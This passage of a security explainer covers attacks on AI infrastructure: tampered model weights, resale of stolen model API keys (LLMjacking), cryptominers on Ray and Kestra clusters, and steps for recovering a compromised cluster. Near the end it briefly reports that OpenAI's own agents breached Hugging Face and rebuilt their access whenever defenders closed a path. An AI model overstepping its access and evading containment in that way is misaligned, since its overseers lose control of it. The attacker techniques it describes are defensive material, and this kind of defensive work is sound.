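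Whether other protections would have helped depends on what else the intruder had:

| What the intruder controls | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Write token; servers don't check signatures | Loads altered weights | Loads original weights |
| Write token; servers check signatures | Refuses to load the model | Loads original weights |
| Write token and signing credential | Loads altered weights | Loads original weights |
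| Both credentials and the servers' settings | Loads altered weights | Loads altered weights |

If the intruder had also deleted the original files, Server B would have failed to start. That outage would be inconvenient, but people would notice it sooner than a slightly different model. An automated job that regularly copied the label's newest hash into Server B's settings would remove this protection, because it would have copied the intruder's hash too.

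Fixing a model's version by hash also doesn't help if that version was already malicious. Mir2k's templates became active only on 26 November, after people had begun downloading the models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that earlier copies contained the trojan but not the instruction to unpack it. Someone who had fixed the earlier version by hash would have avoided the new template but still had the trojan on their disk.

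## Stopping the theft of paid access to hosted models

In LLMjacking, a thief profits from a hosted model by running it on the victim's account, without copying or altering the model. The cloud security company Sysdig named the attack in May 2024. Like cryptomining, it makes money from stolen access, but the thief doesn't need to run anything on the victim's machines.

### From stolen keys to a subscription

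Thieves collect keys in bulk from public code, compromised hosts and AI gateways, which each hold many keys. Another source is infostealers, malware that copies saved logins from people's computers. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that this data includes session tokens, which let a thief into an AI account without logging in. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes a group that persuaded people to copy their access tokens from the real service and paste them into a fake web page.

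Next, the thieves test the keys. A working cloud key may not give access to any models, so their tools check for that separately. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) describes tools that try each stolen AWS credential in several regions of Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several companies, and save the ones that work. The test messages cost almost nothing, and some tools also check how much credit the account has, according to O RLY CYBER (2026), a security news account that summarised the research. A few tiny requests from an unfamiliar address may therefore be the only warning before heavy use begins.

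The thieves can then sort the keys by which models they give access to and by quota, the provider's limit on an account's usage over a given period. If an account can't use the model they want, they may be able to enable it. According to Morin's *LLMjacking* (2026), attackers at first used whatever models the victim already had and later began trying to enable others. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that in several of the break-ins Google investigated in 2026, the victim had never used hosted models.

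Finally, a reseller puts the working keys behind a proxy, a server that forwards each customer's requests with a stolen key. Customers never see the keys, so they can't use them without the reseller. When a victim revokes a key, the proxy can switch to another, so the reseller loses little. Google calls these proxies "LLM Mixers". *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some criminals now specialise in breaking in while others run the resale.

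### Why people buy stolen access

The most obvious reason to buy resold access is price. Techzine describes a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40–60% off. Another service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while one victim company was billed for almost $1 million of the costs. The reseller would need to sell about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to bring in $1 million, so the victim probably lost much more than the reseller earned. Sugue reports the connection between that service and the victim as fact, but David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, says only that Google believes what appears to be the same service runs on stolen keys.

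Other buyers can't get their own accounts. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, a follow-up from later in 2024, found that buyers included people a provider had banned and organisations in sanctioned countries. The provider sees the victim's account, so blocking the buyer's name or country has no effect. The Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude used resellers for similar reasons.

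Attackers can also use stolen access to carry out further attacks. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. The attacker uses the model for free, and the provider's records show the activity under the victim's account. If the provider notices the hacking, it may suspend that account, leaving the victim with an outage as well as a bill.

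### Estimates, attempts and losses

The widely repeated cost of $46,000 a day comes from Sysdig's first report on LLMjacking, which malware.news reposted as *LLMjacking*. Sysdig calculated this figure for the worst case, in which a thief used Anthropic's Claude 2 up to the quota in several regions all day. No victim had received such a bill. The attackers were using a proxy, and Sysdig thought they probably meant to sell access, but it had no proof.

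In its follow-up, Sysdig raised the potential cost to over $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model. CyberInsider then reported this estimate as the actual cost of some attacks. It also gave a measured figure from Sysdig's data, more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock on 11 July 2024.

The marketplace with the 40–60% discount was part of Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which the company Pillar Security studied using honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or about 972 a day. These were attempts on decoys, so they don't show how many companies lost money. Some may also have been unrelated to resale, because by the end of January 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign looking for ways into internal systems. Attacks began within hours of a server appearing in public scan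 results, which is more useful for defenders to know than the number of sessions.

CrowdStrike, another security company, investigated an attack on a real victim in May 2026, described in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026). The attacker started with a long-lived cloud key that gave no access to models, then obtained temporary credentials with wider permissions and completed the provider's access requirements. They sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's rate limits slowed them down. The requests varied in length and went to several models and regions, which suggests that a reseller's customers were sending them. CrowdStrike gave no final bill, but if every request had succeeded and produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, the two minutes would have cost about $6,000.

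METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is one of the few named victims. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that someone stole one of METR's keys in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of credits, and that nobody noticed for weeks. METR wasn't paying for its tokens, so that figure doesn't measure its losses. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) adds that a later campaign against METR failed to reach its internal data.

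The best evidence of actual bills comes from Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access. Sysdig had calculated a loss of that size two years before Mandiant observed one. These are the worst cases, and the typical loss is probably much smaller, since a company that loses $300 is unlikely to hire Mandiant. A provider may also waive some of the charges.

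### React2Keys and who paid for it

In November 2026, one attacker automated most of this process. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* describes a campaign against websites that had not fixed React2Shell, a year-old flaw in a popular web framework. *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations* (Faisal, 2026) dates the campaign to 9–19 November. CloudSEK, a threat-intelligence company, got into the attacker's systems and recovered a log of 1.9 million lines, so its figures come from the attacker's records.

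The attacker took more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 hosts belonging to at least 400 organisations. One organisation can own many hosts, although some summaries call the hosts "victims". The credentials include database passwords, payment credentials and cryptocurrency keys as well as keys for AI models. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an earlier, smaller campaign that Cisco tracked took OpenAI and Anthropic keys, among other secrets, in attacks on at least 766 servers.

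IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) reports that the attacker's software estimated what each stolen secret was worth and tested the most valuable ones first, trying AI keys at about ten providers. If a stolen AWS account didn't have access to Anthropic's models, a script filled in the form to request it. Arghire's *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (2026) reports that the attacker also stockpiled valuable credentials. A key that nobody misused in November may therefore still be at risk.

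It is less clear whether stolen model access paid for the attack. CloudSEK says the attacker was "using stolen resources to fuel further attacks". IntelFusions reports that the attacker ran scanning software inside a stolen AWS account and used stolen logins for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run AI requests on victims' subscriptions. The scanning shows that the attacker charged part of the campaign to at least one victim's cloud account. The AI requests are weaker evidence, because Faisal describes them as tests of the stolen logins.

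Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, goes further and says that victims paid for most of the campaign. Neither IntelFusions nor ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026), which also summarises CloudSEK's findings, states what share victims paid for. The findings they describe support the claim that victims paid for some of the scanning and some AI requests, but don't establish that stolen model access financed the campaign.

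A company that ran an affected server should replace the server's secrets and check its AI usage since 9 November. It should also remove any unfamiliar SSH key, because the attacker added one to compromised machines.

### What a stolen key can cost

Suppose a thief uses a stolen key to send 1,000 requests a minute, each answer is 2,000 tokens long, and the provider charges $15 per million output tokens.

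1,000 × 2,000 = 2 million tokens a minute

2 × $15 = $30 a minute

$30 × 1,440 minutes = $43,200 a day

The true bill would be higher, because providers also charge for input. The request rate is realistic, since the attacker in one of Mandiant's cases made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, or over 1,000 a minute. At $43,200 a day, a thief would run up $1 million in about 23 days. The cost is proportional to the price per token, so a model at $5 per million tokens would cost $14,400 a day.

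Suppose the theft starts at 18:00 on Friday and the company's staff return at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later. Suppose also that the thief keeps going and that a spending limit, once reached, stays in force until Monday. The table compares a $500 daily spending limit with a quota of 100,000 output tokens a minute, which limits the thief to $1.50 a minute.

| Protection | How long the thief can use the key | Charge |
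|---|---|---|
| None | 63 hours | $113,400 |
| Email alert at $500, unread until Monday | 63 hours | $113,400 |
| Hard cap at $500, usage counted at once | 17 minutes | $500 |
| Hard cap at $500, usage counted eight hours late | 8 hours 17 minutes | $14,900 |
| Token quota only | 63 hours | $5,670 |
| Token quota, and the same late cap | 13 hours 33 minutes | $1,220 |

The delay makes a large difference, and cloud billing figures can appear hours after the usage they describe. A cap or alert that relies on them can't react any sooner. Counts of requests and tokens usually arrive faster, so they are a better basis for alarms, with the bill as a second check. A quota also limits the damage during the delay, as the last row shows.

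In one of Mandiant's cases, the attacker repeatedly created and deleted service accounts while checking the provider's billing page to see how much they were costing the victim. By the time a charge appeared, the account responsible might no longer exist, so a responder in such a case needs the log of created accounts as well as the list of current ones.

Quotas should limit tokens as well as requests. A limit of 50 requests a minute caps spending at the same $1.50 a minute if each answer is 2,000 tokens long. But a thief who asks for 20,000-token answers can spend ten times as much without exceeding the request limit.

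### Why abuse looks like normal use

The provider checks that a key is valid but not who is using it. A thief can send the same kind of question to the same model as an employee would. When resellers of stolen access mix many customers' requests together, the combined traffic looks much like that of any company with a busy AI product.

Shivam lists some signs of possible abuse, such as a sudden rise in requests, unfamiliar models or regions, and activity outside working hours. These work well for a company that uses little AI, but are less reliable for one whose usage already varies widely, for example because its engineers run large tests overnight. METR does a lot of model testing, which may partly explain why the theft went unnoticed for so long.

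A patient reseller can also avoid causing a spike. With 1,000 stolen keys, they could take $20 of usage a day from each and have $20,000 a day to sell. Each victim's bill would rise by about $600 a month, which many companies would mistake for ordinary growth.

A company can catch theft of its paid access by comparing the provider's records with its own. If its application logged 40,000 requests yesterday and the provider charged for 46,000, something else sent the other 6,000. The cause may be harmless, such as a script that someone forgot to log, but the company can find out by checking which key the requests used and which network addresses they came from. This comparison only works if each key belongs to one application.

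### Choosing limits and alarms

Separate keys for each team or application make that comparison possible and let the company revoke one key without stopping everything else. However, the company then has more keys to store and replace, and more that could leak. An AI gateway's virtual keys can reduce this work, but their budgets limit only requests that pass through the gateway. A thief who steals the provider key behind the gateway can send requests directly to the provider, so the provider account needs its own limit.

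The choice between a hard cap and an alert depends on how much harm an interruption would do. An experiment that normally costs $50 a day can have a hard cap of $100, because little is lost if it stops overnight. A customer-support service may need a much higher cap, and an alert that notifies someone on duty well before spending reaches it. An attacker can also cause an outage by spending up to the cap. CrowdStrike found that attackers sometimes run up a victim's AI costs purely to do harm, which it calls cost harvesting. If each team has its own cap, an attacker who steals one team's key can't shut down the others this way.

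Limits by region and model cause little disruption if the company's needs are stable. Some providers apply quotas separately in each region, so a thief with access to ten regions could spend $21,600 a day instead of the $2,160 in the example. Blocking all but one region brings the maximum back to $2,160. However, engineers then have to ask before trying a new model, and the company may lose spare capacity that it needs when its usual region is busy.

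Full logs of requests and answers show what the thief used the model for, which helps if the provider asks about misuse. But they also contain customers' conversations, which another intruder could steal. Most detection requires only the time, key, network address, model, region and number of tokens for each request. The company can keep the full text for a short period, or only for the keys it considers most at risk.

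An alarm that alerts staff when someone activates a new model or AI service probably gives the most protection for the effort. Activations are rare enough for a person to check each one, and the alarm can go off before the thief runs up any charges. Google advises treating any unauthorised activation as a critical incident. In CrowdStrike's case, the company could have noticed the blocked attempts, the permission change or the request for model access before the burst of traffic. The alarm doesn't help when the victim already uses the model the thief wants.

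These limits offer little protection if the stolen credential has permission to change them. *AWSの漏洩したアクセスキーを悪用しAmazon Bedrockを不正利用 AIモデル料金を被害者負担にする「LLMjacking」* (三村, 2026) reports a case from FortiGuard Labs in which an attacker used a long-lived key with full administrator rights to run paid models on the victim's account. A thief with such a key can raise quotas, open regions and turn off alarms. The company should keep control of these settings in a separate administrative account, and allow application keys only to send requests to the models the applications need.

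Someone also has to be able to revoke a key at any hour without first finding out which team owns it. At $30 a minute, an hour spent looking for the owner costs $1,800.

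## Finding cryptomining and other unauthorised use of compute

The use of stolen access to hosted models eventually appears on a provider's bill, but unauthorised use of the victim's own machines may not, because the company already owns or rents them. Cryptomining uses only the owner's electricity and processor time, so a miner can go unnoticed for a long time on a cluster where new programs start all day.

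### How a miner earns coins

A cryptocurrency is a list of transactions that many computers keep jointly. To add the next batch of transactions, called a block, a miner must find a number that gives the block a hash below a set target. The only known method is guessing, and each guess uses a little electricity and processor time. The first miner to find such a number receives new coins. As more machines join, the network makes the target harder to meet, so blocks keep arriving at about the same rate. A single server might take years to find a valid number, so most miners join a pool, which divides the guessing and shares the coins among its members.

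XMRig, a free mining program that criminals often install, is mainly used to mine Monero. Monero's hashing method, RandomX, runs a short random program for each guess and needs about 2 MB of fast memory per guess in progress. Ordinary processors (CPUs) do this well, but GPUs do it badly because they are built to repeat the same arithmetic on many numbers at once.

An alarm on GPU load can miss a miner that runs on a GPU server's CPUs. If the miner takes over the CPU cores that prepare training data, the GPUs have to wait for that data, and their load may even fall.

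### Ray's disputed flaw

The longest-running case involves Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs over many machines. In November 2023 researchers published five flaws in it, including one, catalogued as CVE-2023-48022, that let anyone who could connect to a Ray cluster submit a job to it without a password.

Anyscale, Ray's developer, fixed the other four but disputed this one. *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so the network around the cluster has to keep outsiders out. The company also feared that users would rely too much on built-in authentication, but promised to add it as an extra layer.

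The argument is consistent, but it depends on users reading the documentation and closing their networks, and many did neither. The dispute also left administrators without a fixed version to install. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a catalogue entry last changed in October 2026, rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and still marks it as disputed.

Attackers were using the flaw by late 2023. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe that first campaign in *ShadowRay 2.0*. Their company, Oligo Security, disclosed it in March 2024 as ShadowRay. The attackers ran cryptominers on other people's clusters and stole secrets and data from them. Anyscale responded with a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet.

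### ShadowRay 2.0

In November 2025 Oligo found a different group, IronErn440, using the same flaw. The group may have been active since September 2024. It sent test jobs to Ray servers across the internet. If a server ran the job, it contacted an address the group was watching, which showed that the server was open to attack.

The attackers then submitted a job that counted the cluster's CPUs and GPUs and requested 60% of them. Another job used Ray's scheduling to run the malware on every node, so they could spread without exploiting another flaw. They gave the miner names that looked like those of operating system components, and set each machine to download their latest scripts every 15 minutes. GitLab, where they kept the scripts, removed their account on 5 November. They moved to GitHub five days later, and when GitHub blocked them, they were back within two hours.

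On one cluster of more than a thousand machines, researchers saw 60% of the nodes running at full load. Limiting the miner to 60% of the nodes may make the cluster's average load look unremarkable, but it doesn't necessarily hide the miner on an individual node.

The group also mined on GPUs. On one cluster of Nvidia A100s, 23.9 GB of GPU memory was in use while Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity. The group later added Rigel, a GPU miner.

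Lumelsky and Elbaz say that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, though some accounts give this figure as the number compromised. They say that some of the servers were honeypots and that a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised, but they don't say how large that portion was.

The growth since the first campaign is uncertain too. Oligo recalls "a few thousand" exposed servers in early 2024, while Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts that March. Scanners use different methods to recognise a Ray server, so comparing one company's early count with another's later one is a poor measure of how many more people run Ray carelessly.

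### Ray gets authentication

Three days after Oligo's findings came out, Ray's developer announced token authentication, which requires every request to include a shared secret. It was off by default, although Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, described it as "opt-out", which an administrator could take to mean that it was on. VulnCheck, which catalogues software flaws, listed the lack of authentication by default as a separate flaw and rated it 9.3.

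| Ray version | Token authentication |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | None |
| 2.52.0 (26 November 2025) to 2.58 | Off unless an administrator turns it on |
| 2.59 (2 October 2026) and 2.60 | On by default for clusters that a script starts on its own machine; a main node started by hand without a token runs unprotected and logs a warning |
| 2.61 | On by default for every cluster |

At the end of November 2026, the newest version of Ray on PyPI was 2.60.1, so the safest default had not yet been released. Older versions will stay in use for some time. According to pepy.tech's *ray*, versions 2.53 to 2.58 made up more than half of all Ray downloads over three months of 2026. Automated build systems account for some of those downloads, so their share of running clusters may differ.

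In August 2026 attention turned to another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which affects people who run Ray on their own computers. Ray tried to reject requests from web browsers by checking how the sender identified itself, but scripts in Firefox and Safari could change that identification. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that attackers could combine this weakness with a trick that makes a browser treat a malicious site and the local Ray program as the same place. An attacker could then run commands on a developer's machine if the developer visited a malicious page or loaded a malicious advertisement.

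Version 2.52.0 fixed this flaw. On 17 August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies three days to act. A firewall around the cluster doesn't help, because the request comes from the developer's own browser. Upgrading helps, but it doesn't turn on authentication, so a cluster that CVE-2023-48022 left open to strangers can still be open afterwards.

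Miners were still getting in through Ray that November. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes a group that used an exposed Ray job agent, the component that starts jobs on a node. The group installed a rootkit and altered the Nvidia library that monitoring programs use to read GPU activity. On such a machine, a monitoring tool may report idle GPUs because the altered library returns false readings.

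### The Kestra break-in

The Kestra case that Microsoft published in August 2026 shows how little an intruder needs after gaining access to a tool that runs code. Kestra runs automated workflows, which can include shell commands. Microsoft thinks the attackers used a flaw that let them skip the login page and define workflows like any other user.

The intruders' workflow opened two shell sessions in quick succession. In the second, they collected secrets from the other containers' settings. They then downloaded XMRig from a public site, renamed it, started it in the background and connected it to a Monero pool. They also protected some of their files against deletion. A later workflow collected more data and saved it in Kestra's storage, which left fewer files on disk. A responder who searched only the disk could have missed what the intruders had gathered.

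The miner was the most noticeable part of this break-in, but the stolen settings may have been worth more than the mining. Anyone who finds a miner should assume that the intruder has also read every credential on the machine.

### Rival miners

Two miners on one machine each get about half the processor time, so intruders often remove other miners. The attackers in the LiteLLM gateway case deleted other miners' scheduled tasks. IronErn440 killed rival miners by name, blocked connections to their pools, and killed other programs using more than 25% of a CPU.

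A rule like that can also kill the owner's work. If several training jobs stop without an error of their own, it is worth checking for a miner as well as a hardware fault. An intruder who removes someone else's miner leaves evidence that at least two groups have been on the machine. If a known miner disappears before anyone has cleaned up, a better-hidden one may have replaced it.

### Other uses of a stolen cluster

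IronErn440 also used its victims' clusters for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic or connections until it stops responding. Some of the attacks were aimed at a port that mining pools commonly use, so the targets may have been competitors. Clusters are useful for these attacks because they have fast network connections, and the target's logs show the compromised cluster's address.

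The attackers also used the same compromised clusters to scan for other Ray servers to infect. A company may therefore first learn of such an intrusion when someone outside it complains about being scanned.

An intruder can also use a compromised cluster to run their own AI jobs. For example, someone who has stolen a large model's weights needs several GPUs to run the model. There is much less public evidence of this than of mining. Fireworks confirmed that an intruder ran an unauthorised workload on its development machines, but has not said what the workload was. An intruder's AI job would be hard to tell apart from the owner's jobs, since it would use the same software and GPUs.

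### What an eight-GPU server earns a thief

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of renting an A100 at $3–4 an hour in November 2025. At that price, a server with eight of them costs $24–32 an hour, or $576–768 a day.

Mining income depends on the coin's price and on how many other people are mining, both of which change daily. Monero's network adds a block about every two minutes, or 720 a day, and pays 0.6 coins for each. If the server's CPUs make 100,000 guesses a second, the whole network makes 5 billion, and a coin is worth $400, the server earns

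(100,000 / 5,000,000,000) × 720 × 0.6 × $400 = $3.46 a day

Mining another coin on the GPUs might add $1 a day for each GPU, which brings the total to $11.46.

| What the thief does | Income per day |
|---|---|
| Mines on the CPUs | $3.46 |
| Mines on the CPUs and GPUs | $11.46 |
| Rents out the server at half price | $288–384 |
| Sells $43,200 of stolen model access at half price | $21,600 |

The hash rates, coin price and GPU income are round assumptions, but mining would have to earn about 25 times as much to match even the lower rental price. A server drawing 6 kilowatts uses $14.40 of electricity a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is more than the coins are worth, so the owner would lose money by mining and a thief profits only because someone else pays for the power.

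The last row is for a stolen key rather than the server, and it assumes that customers want everything the key can supply. Even a reseller with only six customers, each paying $60 a month for stolen model access, would bring in $360 a month, compared with about $344 from mining on the whole server.

Attackers still mine because it takes less work than reselling stolen access, which involves finding customers, collecting payment and keeping the service running when victims revoke keys. A miner only needs an address to receive coins, because the mining pool handles everything else. The same script also works on ordinary servers with no GPUs or model keys, and running it on one more machine costs almost nothing. A thousand servers like the one above would bring in $11,460 a day.

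Intruders can also mine while doing other things. The LiteLLM attackers stole keys and prepared to mine on the same machine. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on mining through gateways that gave access to paid models, which seem more valuable. Other criminals have moved away from mining, such as the operator of PCPJack, who collects credentials and installs no miner. But mining remains widespread, and Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes another recent mining botnet, a network of machines under one attacker's control.

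### Comparing the machines with the schedule

Miners are easier to find on a shared cluster because the scheduler keeps a record of what should be running. The quickest check is to list every job and find the person or automated pipeline responsible for it. A job that nobody recognises deserves attention even if it uses little compute, since attackers often send a small test job first. Many unrecognised jobs will be harmless, such as a nightly task set up by someone who has since left the company. Ray makes this check harder because everyone on a cluster uses the same token, which therefore can't be used to identify who submitted a job.

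Next, the responder compares each node's CPU load with the jobs assigned to it. If 54 of a node's 64 cores are busy but its only job requested 16, the responder has to account for the other 38. They may be running a backup, a program left over from a crashed job, or a script that uses more cores than the researcher requested. The responder checks nodes individually because a cluster-wide average can hide a miner that runs on only some of them.

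Any measurement taken on the node could be false if the intruder controls it. Power readings from the rack and a cloud provider's own measurement of CPU load are harder to fake because they come from outside the machine. Eight A100s under full load draw a couple of kilowatts more than idle ones. GPU memory in use without any GPU activity is a weaker sign. It revealed a hidden miner in ShadowRay 2.0, but people often produce the same pattern by leaving a notebook open with a model loaded.

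Mining can also be detected in network traffic, because a miner has to keep receiving work from its pool and sending back results. Security companies publish lists of pool addresses, and a match is good evidence of mining, although a security researcher's test can also cause one. The lack of a match is weaker evidence, because attackers can disguise their traffic. IronErn440 encrypted its pool traffic and used the same port as ordinary secure websites, and an intruder can also hide the pool's address behind their own server. Listing the outside addresses a training node needs and investigating connections to any others is often easier, but jobs that collect data from the web will constantly trigger alerts.

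Unexpected child processes (programs started by other programs) are most useful as a warning sign on machines with a narrow purpose. An AI gateway has little reason to start a shell, so an alarm there is rarely wrong. Kestra and Ray routinely start shells and scripts, so the same alarm would go off all day. On those systems, it is better to look for programs running from temporary folders, or for a process that has the name of a Linux kernel worker but also a program file on disk, which real kernel workers don't have. Microsoft also points to a Linux module that miners often load to change low-level CPU settings, which speeds up RandomX. Few production servers need the module, apart from those where engineers are testing performance.

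Billing records are the last thing to check because they arrive late and often show no sign of misuse. A miner on a server that the company rents around the clock doesn't change the rental cost. The bill rises when an intruder starts new machines, or when the cluster automatically rents more to handle the extra load, but a large new training run raises it in much the same way.

Requiring two signs of misuse before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. On a cluster of 500 nodes, a check that wrongly flags 2% of nodes each day produces 10 false alarms a day, and one that wrongly flags 1% produces 5. If their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly flag the same node on the same day only about once every ten days. In practice the errors are partly related, because a big download can raise both CPU load and network traffic. Requiring two signs also misses some miners, so the rule is better suited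 to alerts that wake someone at night than to choosing what to review the next morning.

### Keeping strangers from submitting jobs

Most of these attacks began with a management interface that was open to the internet, so closing it does more to protect a cluster than any alarm. The owner should check from outside the network, because an interface that looks private in its settings may still be reachable. Test clusters and laptops need the same care, because a Ray dashboard that accepts connections from every network is open to everyone on the same office or home Wi-Fi.

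Job submission should also require authentication, even on a private network, because an intruder on any machine in the network could otherwise submit jobs. Ray supports token authentication, but according to its documentation, the tokens never expire, are stored unencrypted in a file on each node, and are sent unencrypted unless the administrator sets up a secure connection. An intruder who gets onto one node can therefore read the token and submit jobs to the whole cluster. Token authentication still stops outsiders who scan the internet for open clusters, as the attackers in both ShadowRay campaigns did.

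Per-user quotas limit how much compute a thief can use with one stolen account. If each researcher on a 1,000-GPU cluster can use at most 16 GPUs, a thief with one researcher's login can use at most 16, and the researcher will probably notice when their own jobs have to wait. Quotas work only if the scheduler can identify who submitted each job, so a Ray cluster with one shared token needs a system in front of it that identifies individual users. Quotas don't stop a miner that an intruder starts directly on a node, because it doesn't go through the scheduler.

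## Recovering a compromised cluster

Closing an open interface keeps new intruders out but doesn't remove one who is already on the nodes. The responder has to remove that intruder before replacing the stolen credentials, or the intruder may steal the new ones too.

### The order of work

| Step | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|
| Isolate the affected hosts | Every later step takes time, which a connected intruder can use to copy files and reach other machines |
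| Preserve memory, disks and logs | Rebuilding a host destroys them |
| Revoke credentials, starting with the widest reach | Isolating a host doesn't stop a thief from using copied credentials elsewhere |
| Rebuild hosts from known images | A host that someone has cleaned by hand may still contain malware |
| Issue new credentials, only to rebuilt hosts | An intruder who is still on a host can steal its new keys too |
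| Verify models and data | An intruder who controls a host can falsify checks made on it |
| Check bills | Charges can arrive hours or days after the misuse |
| Notify those affected | The company now knows most of what the intruder could have taken |

The responder should use an external firewall or the cloud provider's controls to disconnect a compromised host, because the intruder may control the host's own network settings. The host should stay switched on, since turning it off erases its memory, and some malware and copies of credentials exist only there. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, attackers have taken LiteLLM's master key from the running gateway program.

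Copying the memory of a large GPU node can be slow. At one gigabyte a second, 2 TB takes 33 minutes. One person can revoke credentials while another copies the memory, because revocation happens at the service that issued the credentials. One exception is deleting a Kubernetes pod to invalidate its token, which also deletes the pod's local files and logs, so the responder should save those first.

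Responders should first revoke signing keys and administrator credentials, such as the one Hugging Face had reused across many clusters, because an attacker who holds them can create replacements for anything revoked later. Closing several access routes at once also helps. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path.

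Short-lived tokens that haven't expired need revoking too. AWS lets an administrator reject all of a role's sessions issued before a chosen time. Credentials need revoking even if nobody seems to have used them. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights*, which covers the first half of 2026, found criminals using credentials months after a different group had stolen them.

Rebuilding is safer than cleaning because intruders often leave several ways back. In the LiteLLM gateway case, they added an SSH key and scheduled tasks, gave their programs the names of system services, and protected files against deletion. Someone who removed the miner and the SSH key could easily have missed the rest. The image used for rebuilding must date from before the break-in, and the responder must close the original entry route before reconnecting the host.

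The first notice often can't wait for the other steps, even though notification comes last in the table. EU law generally gives a company 72 hours after discovering a breach of personal data to tell the regulator. Braintrust, whose software tests AI applications, discovered an intrusion on 4 May 2026 and emailed its customers the next day, according to SecurityWeek. The email was useful even though the investigation had barely begun, because the intruders had probably reached customers' keys for AI providers.

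### Why new keys must wait for a rebuilt host

Microsoft's RAGFlow case shows what can happen if a company replaces keys too early. Administrators enter their model-provider keys on RAGFlow's settings page.

The first sign of the attack was that the RAGFlow server fetched a web address supplied by the attackers. Several days later, they were running code inside its container. They added a hidden file to the application and changed its start-up code to load that file every time the application started. Whenever someone entered a provider key, the hidden code sent the attackers the key, the provider's name, the model's name and the address for requests.

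The code suppressed its own errors, so the settings page kept working even if the theft failed. The attackers also did not install a miner, which might have given them away.

Suppose an administrator learns at 10:00 that the company's provider keys have leaked, creates new ones, enters them in RAGFlow and revokes the old ones. The company rebuilds the host at 15:00. The attackers get the new keys just after 10:00 and still have them after the rebuild, when everyone believes the problem is over. If the administrator had revoked the old keys at 10:00 and entered new ones only after the rebuild, RAGFlow would have been unavailable for five hours, but the attackers would not have got the new keys.

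Rebuilding with the same version of RAGFlow would also be risky. Microsoft could not determine which flaw the attackers used, but it lists four published ones that might explain the break-in. A company in this position should install a version that fixes all four and take the server off the public internet.

### Stopping a long training run

A team in the middle of a long training run has good reason to resist isolating its nodes. Suppose a company has ten days left in a run on 96 GPUs at $3 an hour each, or $288 an hour in total. If it stops, it has to go back 11 hours to a checkpoint from before the break-in and wait 35 hours for clean nodes. The 46-hour delay costs about $13,200.

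If the company lets the run continue with the intruder inside, it will spend another $69,000 on weights that the intruder could have altered. On these figures, stopping is cheaper if the chance of later having to throw that work away is more than about one in five. The comparison leaves out the credentials, customer data and checkpoints that the intruder could take during those ten days, which may be worth far more than the computing time.

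A better reason to wait briefly is that isolating the first suspicious node immediately may alert an intruder who has access to five others. Watching for an hour can reveal the other nodes, so the responder can isolate them all at once. But an intruder may need only minutes to copy a model, so it makes sense to restrict outgoing traffic while watching and to set an end time in advance.

If a team blocks the nodes' internet access and lets the run finish, the intruder cannot copy the weights out, but a program they have already installed can still change the weights. It is reasonable to save a last checkpoint before stopping if the team keeps that file apart as evidence and restarts from an older one. Frequent checkpoints make the decision to stop easier because they reduce the work lost.

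IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to pause some training projects while it improved the security of its research systems. OpenAI's own agents had caused the breach, so the company was trying to contain its models rather than remove an intruder.

### How Hugging Face recovered

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face closed the two flaws in its dataset processing that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised nodes, and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened its admission controls, the rules that Kubernetes applies before starting a pod. The agents had taken over a node through a pod with access to the node's disk, and such rules can block pods of that kind. The company advised its users to change their access tokens and review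 recent activity on their accounts.

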